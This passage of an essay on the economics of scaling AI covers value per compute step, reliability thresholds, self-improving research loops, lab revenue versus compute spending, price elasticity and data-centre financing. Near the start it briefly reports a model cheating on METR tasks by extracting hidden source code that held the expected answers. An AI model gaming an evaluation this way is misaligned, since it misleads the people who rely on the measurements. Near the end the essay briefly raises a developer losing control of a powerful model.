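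The direction of the trend is much clearer than its speed, because the exact figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. In June METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

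Even if all this is right, a task twice as long may be worth only twice as much, which would leave *b* at about 4. Delegation is one reason it could be worth more than twice as much. Suppose a person needs half an hour to brief an agent and check its work, however long the task. Handing over a one-hour task saves half an hour, a two-hour task saves an hour and a half, and a four-hour task saves three and a half hours. The first doubling triples the saving, which is about the rate that *b* = 10 requires. The second multiplies it by 2.3, and later doublings by little more than 2. If longer tasks also take longer to check, the saving grows more slowly.

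Growth over time looks better for the developers. If value rose only in proportion to the horizon, it would now grow tenfold a year, while the cost of the largest training runs grows about 3.5-fold. But much of the horizon's growth comes from better algorithms, so the gain in value can't all count as a return on compute.

### Thresholds

A model that is too unreliable to trust may be worth nothing to a user, and a slightly better one may be worth a lot. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out when this happens. "Jagged" means that a model does well on one task and badly on a very similar one. Gans places tasks along a line, with points scattered at random where the model has the correct answer. Between these points the model interpolates. Its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap, and users can't see where the gaps are.

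Users also encounter wide gaps more often than they would expect from the average gap. Gans compares the model to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the crossing is on the long one, so the average a person experiences is 6.8. A user who can tolerate 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though its average span is within their limit. More training fills in points and shortens every gap, but the relative unevenness remains.

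In this model, using the AI blindly is worthwhile only when the density of known points passes a threshold. If a perfectly reliable answer is worth 1, Gans's formulas imply that using the AI at *k* times the threshold density is worth 1 − 1/*k*. That is 0 at the threshold, 0.9 at ten times the density and 0.99 at a hundred times, so the first tenfold increase past the threshold adds ten times as much value as the second.

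For a single kind of work, a step is worth a great deal when it brings the model to the threshold, and far less after that. Across the whole economy, the value per step could stay high if each one opened up new and more valuable work. Tasks where errors cost ten times as much need ten times the density, so the thresholds are spread out, but nobody knows whether the work beyond the later ones is valuable enough to keep the value per step high. A model can also become valuable before it reaches a threshold if it reliably indicates when it is unsure, because users can then use it only where it is strong. Improving those warnings may then be a cheaper investment than a larger training run.

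### One model for many users

A developer pays for training once and can then sell the model to everyone. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, call such a model non-rival, because one customer's use leaves no less for others. A larger market makes the next step easier to justify, although it does not by itself raise *b*, since it multiplies the value of the old and new models equally. If a model earns only its training cost from 10 million customers, the next model must be worth ten times as much to justify a training run ten times larger. With 100 million similar customers, the first model earns ten times its training cost, and the next needs to be worth only about twice as much.

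Unlike most software, though, AI costs a noticeable amount each time someone uses it. In Amodei's example, running the model costs a quarter of revenue, and larger models and longer reasoning usually cost more per answer. Chips are also limited. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the cost of serving one more request rises without limit as demand approaches the provider's capacity. A rival's better model can also take the customers away, and the number of customers can't keep growing tenfold.

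### AI that speeds up AI research

If a better model also helps researchers build the next one, its value includes part of the value of its successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this loop would speed up with no growth in human staff or compute if three numbers multiplied together exceed 1. The first is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The second is how much effective research effort grows with AI capability. The third is how much capability grows with algorithmic efficiency.

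The available data suggest that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop of AI speeding up AI research to sustain itself. Engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared suggest a figure of roughly 9%, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But that figure has been rising, so Amodei could be right that progress sped up over the summer, even if the loop is still below the threshold. Shortages of compute for experiments, of data or of human judgement could weaken the loop again.

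Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more optimistic about the chances that the loop sustains itself, but finds that two conditions must both hold. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to people limit overall progress. It also has to produce more research per unit of compute, because otherwise the same chips are spread thinly over more tasks. For each condition, Tadepalli estimates how many times the quantity doubles when total research effort doubles, and the loop needs both numbers to be above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and include values below 1. The loop sustained itself in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, and including them would make success less likely.

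Both papers hold compute fixed, so reaching a self-sustaining loop first would be very valuable, and later increases in compute might then be less necessary. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms without improving much at the broader work that the economy pays for.

Their paper describes another loop that is more directly relevant to scaling. Better AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better. Leaving data aside, this loop accelerates by itself if a 1% increase in training compute raises output by more than 1%, which is the same as a value per step above 10. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate this number.

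### Measurements of value per step

Some economic models assume that returns increase. Zhang and Zhang set their returns to scale at 1.3, so ten times the compute and data produce about 20 times as much new AI capital. They argue that AI models become much more valuable as they cross thresholds such as learning to reason or write code, but they don't measure the figure.

Ali Merali's two experiments come closest to measuring what each step is worth. In the translation experiment, Merali set 1,800 tasks and gave each translator one of 13 models or no model. A tenfold increase in a model's compute helped translators work faster and earn more, and it raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

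The later trial, with consultants and other professionals, again used 13 models and a group without AI. Merali paid participants $15 a task and another $15 if experienced professionals judged the work good. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Access to any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, but the differences between models were much smaller. Tenfold more training compute cut working time by about 6%, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The 56% share of yearly progress that Merali credits to compute depends on this estimate, so it is equally uncertain.

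Taken at face value, these figures imply a very low *b*. If AI makes workers 81% more productive and tenfold more compute then speeds them up by another 6%, the total gain rises from 81% to about 93%, so *b* is about 1.14. Such a step is still worth taking if the present model is worth more than about 64 times its cost, which may well be true for society but is unlikely for a developer. Nearly half of the 20% rise in US productivity that Merali projects would come from wider use of the models in the trial, without any further scaling.

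The quality results suggest that people partly limited the gains from better models. When models did the analytical tasks alone, tenfold more compute raised their grades by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best scored above 6. But people working with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the weaker models' drafts and made the best models' drafts worse. Participants had only a text chatbot with limited tools, and the tasks were short, so the trial could not test the long delegated jobs where a high *b* is most plausible.

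Company surveys also show slow progress. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though models had improved a lot over the year. This figure only counts companies, so the effect may have grown at those that already had one.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

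Amodei accepts part of this. He told Patel that large companies need legal, security and staff approvals before they can use even an easy tool, so adoption is very fast but not instant. Patel replied that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes far longer to settle in than an AI that can read every company document in minutes. He suspects adoption is slow because the models still can't do the job. In that case a better model could remove the obstacle, and the next step might be worth a great deal. But if organisations are the obstacle, much of the value will come only after they change. With prices falling at the current rate, a company that takes three years to reorganise will pay less than 1% of today's price for today's best capability, and the developer that paid for the original training run will get little of the benefit.

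## What revenue, spending and prices show

OpenAI's own figures suggest that compute pays for itself. The company's chief financial officer writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that revenue "directly tracks available compute". From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9. Its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extended over a full year, grew tenfold, from $2 billion to just over $20 billion.

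Gigawatts measure electricity, though, and newer chips do more calculation with the same power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the capacity into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. By that measure, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100 equivalents | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
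|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | $20 billion | $10.5 billion | $11,800 |

If compute alone had caused the growth in revenue, the value per step, *b*, would be about 10.5 measured in gigawatts and 6.5 measured in chips. Only the chip figure is comparable with the scaling laws, which relate capability to calculation rather than electricity. Both figures, however, imply that OpenAI's revenue just about kept up with its spending on compute. That spending has roughly tripled each year, as has OpenAI's power capacity, so gigawatts are a fair proxy for cost and the break-even *b* is ten. Measured in chips, the break-even *b* is only about six, because chip prices have been falling.

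In 2026 revenue seems to have fallen slightly behind compute spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. OpenAI had therefore expected about $62 billion, three times its revenue at the end of 2025, which would have kept revenue in line with compute spending.

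The Journal's sources are anonymous, and OpenAI won't explain how it calculates the figure. Two flat months are also weak evidence of a lasting plateau, since revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The reported cause is more informative. The sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and one early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. A developer can buy three times as much compute and still sell little more if customers prefer a rival's model.

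Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter. If a fourfold increase in spending had caused a twelvefold increase in revenue, *b* would be about 60.

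Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a $974 million profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic has made long-term commitments to replace the short-term compute, and its total spending commitments come to about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet them comfortably only if revenue keeps growing fast, but quarterly revenue growth has already slowed from 144% to 47%.

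### Why revenue doesn't measure the return to training

Estimates of *b* for two companies selling similar products range from 6.5 to 60, so they can't all measure a general return to compute. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic books the full price when customers buy through a cloud provider, while OpenAI books only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic also started from a smaller base and was overtaking OpenAI.

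Revenue also drives compute, as Ord objected. Friar describes a cycle in which each raises the other, so the two would rise together even if the latest training run had added very little. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster, which may well be true of a company that was turning users away for lack of chips. But that would be a return on the compute used to serve customers, and it would not justify a larger training run.

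Much of the compute serves existing demand. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Most of the research budget also goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

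Revenue can also grow while the models stay the same, because customers take time to adopt them. You and Bye expect it would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped. But they note that growth has come in bursts when models reached a new level of usefulness. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, after coding agents became good enough for widespread use. These increases fit the idea that value jumps at thresholds, but they can't show how much of the growth came from compute and how much from better training methods, or whether the next threshold will be as valuable.

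### Who gains when prices fall

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave investors a reason to doubt that AI needed so many chips. It released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company.

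DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost left out earlier research and experiments, so it understated the full cost of developing the model. Dario Amodei argued that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was in line with the usual yearly fall. He expected companies to spend the savings on stronger models.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. Nadella likewise expected AI use to rise as the technology became more efficient.

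Nadella's and Amodei's arguments both imply rising demand for chips, but they lead to different conclusions about scaling. If cheaper AI only leads people to use more of it, developers need more chips to serve them but have no particular reason to train larger models. Larger training runs pay off only if customers also want better models.

Revenue is price multiplied by use, so when the price falls, revenue rises only if use grows by a larger factor. Economists call the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1% an elasticity. According to Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities "just above one" from data on two services that sell access to models. If the elasticity were 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise use about 12.6-fold and revenue by only 26%. Dubach imagines a bank with $2 million to spend on AI contract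 review. When the price falls tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts, but nobody has a reason to ask for a larger budget.

Token volumes show a similar pattern. Google processed 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as in May 2024, but most of that growth came in the first year. In the second year, volume rose 6.7-fold, about as fast as the price of a fixed level of performance fell. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, volume grew about 27-fold a year, though some of that growth may have come from customers moving from other sellers. Google doesn't sell its tokens at a fixed level of capability, so none of these comparisons measures revenue directly.

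*The Price of Progress*, cited by Dubach, finds that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks, by contrast, rises 3- to 18-fold a year. Business customers seem willing to pay for these models. Open-weight models handle 19% of business tokens but receive 4% of the spending, so customers pay five to six times as much per token for other models. Amodei's account fits this evidence better than the Jevons paradox does. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the rise in total spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox", but spending would also rise if customers were paying for capabilities that no model had offered before.

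Anthropic's results easily meet the condition for rising revenue, at least over one quarter. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Without those reductions, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion, so about a tenth of the possible increase went to customers through lower prices.

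Competition could increase that share. OpenAI cut prices on two of its latest models after business customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models, according to *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* (The Next Web). Suppliers of compute also take a share. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centres built by its competitor xAI.

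### How long the spending can grow

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total has grown because they started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Their growth would then depend on the growth of the whole industry. To keep quadrupling compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure each year, even with chips getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects this spending to reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion, roughly 7% of current world GDP. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

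Progress could continue even if capex levels off, because companies would still add chips every year and the chips would keep improving. Financial analysts seem to expect capex to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then nearly flat until 2030. But such forecasts have recently been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts raised their forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

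The hyperscalers' spending is also growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in. Capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while cash from their operations has grown about 23%. In June Epoch AI projected that capex would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. All five remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But once capex exceeds operating cash, the companies will have to fund further spending growth from savings, borrowing or new shares. FactSet (2026) finds that they are already turning to debt, share sales and large leases.

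So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind a data-centre programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits when customers install these chips, guarantees most of the repayments on $30 billion of that debt. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Google similarly backs about $15 billion of loans for the buildings.

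Epoch AI concludes from this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The case is persuasive for tens of billions of dollars but less so for trillions. The guarantees leave much of the risk with suppliers whose own sales depend on the boom, so if demand fell, they could lose sales and have to pay out on the guarantees at the same time. Investors can also lose their enthusiasm quickly. Forlini reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its valuation and the amount it wanted. Anthropic, however, raised $81 billion by going public in the same season.

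Whether lenders should be this willing depends on how much revenue the data centres will eventually produce. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach reports a pessimistic estimate by David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, that the industry needed $600 billion of annual revenue to justify its spending. Dubach put actual revenue at $50–100 billion. Cahn's method, which he set out in 2024, doubles Nvidia's chip sales to cover the rest of the data centre, then doubles the result to leave the companies that use the compute a 50% margin. If all $777 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026 went to AI, the same margin would require about $1.55 trillion of revenue. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. But Cahn's method may make the spending look less justified than it is, because it compares one year's spending with one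 year's revenue, while the industry is growing and its chips will earn money for several years.

The figures look better for a single data centre. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the construction cost spread over five years, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt was about $10.5 billion in 2025. The difference has to cover interest, salaries and the profits of the companies that rent out the chips, which helps explain why OpenAI loses money. Still, on these figures the industry could cover the cost of its data centres without raising revenue per gigawatt, if it found enough customers for each new one.

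Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the leading developers to find them. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), he and Dwarkesh Patel discuss total AI capex of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. They expect Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else for chips because the two companies earn more from them. At Cahn's margin, $10 trillion of capex would have to bring in about $20 trillion of revenue over the life of the equipment.

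### What investment can reveal about value

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the capex of the five hyperscalers to estimate how much productivity would have to rise to justify the spending. In its model, a company's best amount of capital rises in proportion to its productivity, so a sudden jump in productivity leads to a surge of investment. For the investment projected for 2027 to break even in this model, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise to about 2.7 times its current level.

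Daron Acemoglu reached a much smaller figure in 2024 by looking at tasks. He estimated that companies could profitably use AI for just under 5% of the economy's work within ten years, saving about 14% of the cost of that work on average. Multiplying the two gives a rise of roughly 0.7% in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

Wachter and Wachter's 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, while Acemoglu's 0.7% covers the whole economy. Wachter and Wachter also estimate that the jump would produce 5 percentage points of extra economic growth by 2030, which is more comparable to Acemoglu's figure. That is about seven times as large, in less than half the time, although part of it comes from building more data centres rather than from higher productivity. Acemoglu's estimate also relies on early studies of AI at work, and models can now do many tasks they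 couldn't do in 2024.

Wachter and Wachter's method assumes that investors are right, so it can be used to work out what they must believe but not whether that belief is correct. Because the model treats the last dollar invested as breaking even, any rise in spending implies a more productive technology, even if the companies are making a mistake. In the late 1990s, telecommunications investment reached about 1.5% of US GDP, and the same reasoning would have implied a large jump in productivity shortly before many of the companies went bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter expect AI investment to reach 2.4% of GDP in 2026. Their calculation also depends on a capex estimate of about $1.09 trillion for 2027, a year for which none of the five companies has given formal guidance.

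Companies may also have good private reasons to invest more than the industry as a whole can earn back. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use its AI models to improve their successors. A developer that fears falling behind may reasonably spend $10 billion to protect $20 billion of revenue, even if its customers gain very little.

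### Private and social returns

Scaling can also be worth it for society even when the companies paying for it lose money, as Merali's productivity estimates suggested. If the price of a task falls from $100 to between $10 and $20 within a year, customers save $80 to $90 per task.

But developers don't bear all the harm either. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. If a developer lost control of a powerful model, the harm could far exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. The boom's financial risks can also spread to others. One question in Patel's interview is whether borrowing for data centres could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries with little AI industry of their own.

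Competition discourages each company from taking these risks fully into account, because a developer that slows down loses customers to its rivals while everyone shares the benefit of the added safety. Although Amodei has called for slower development, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.
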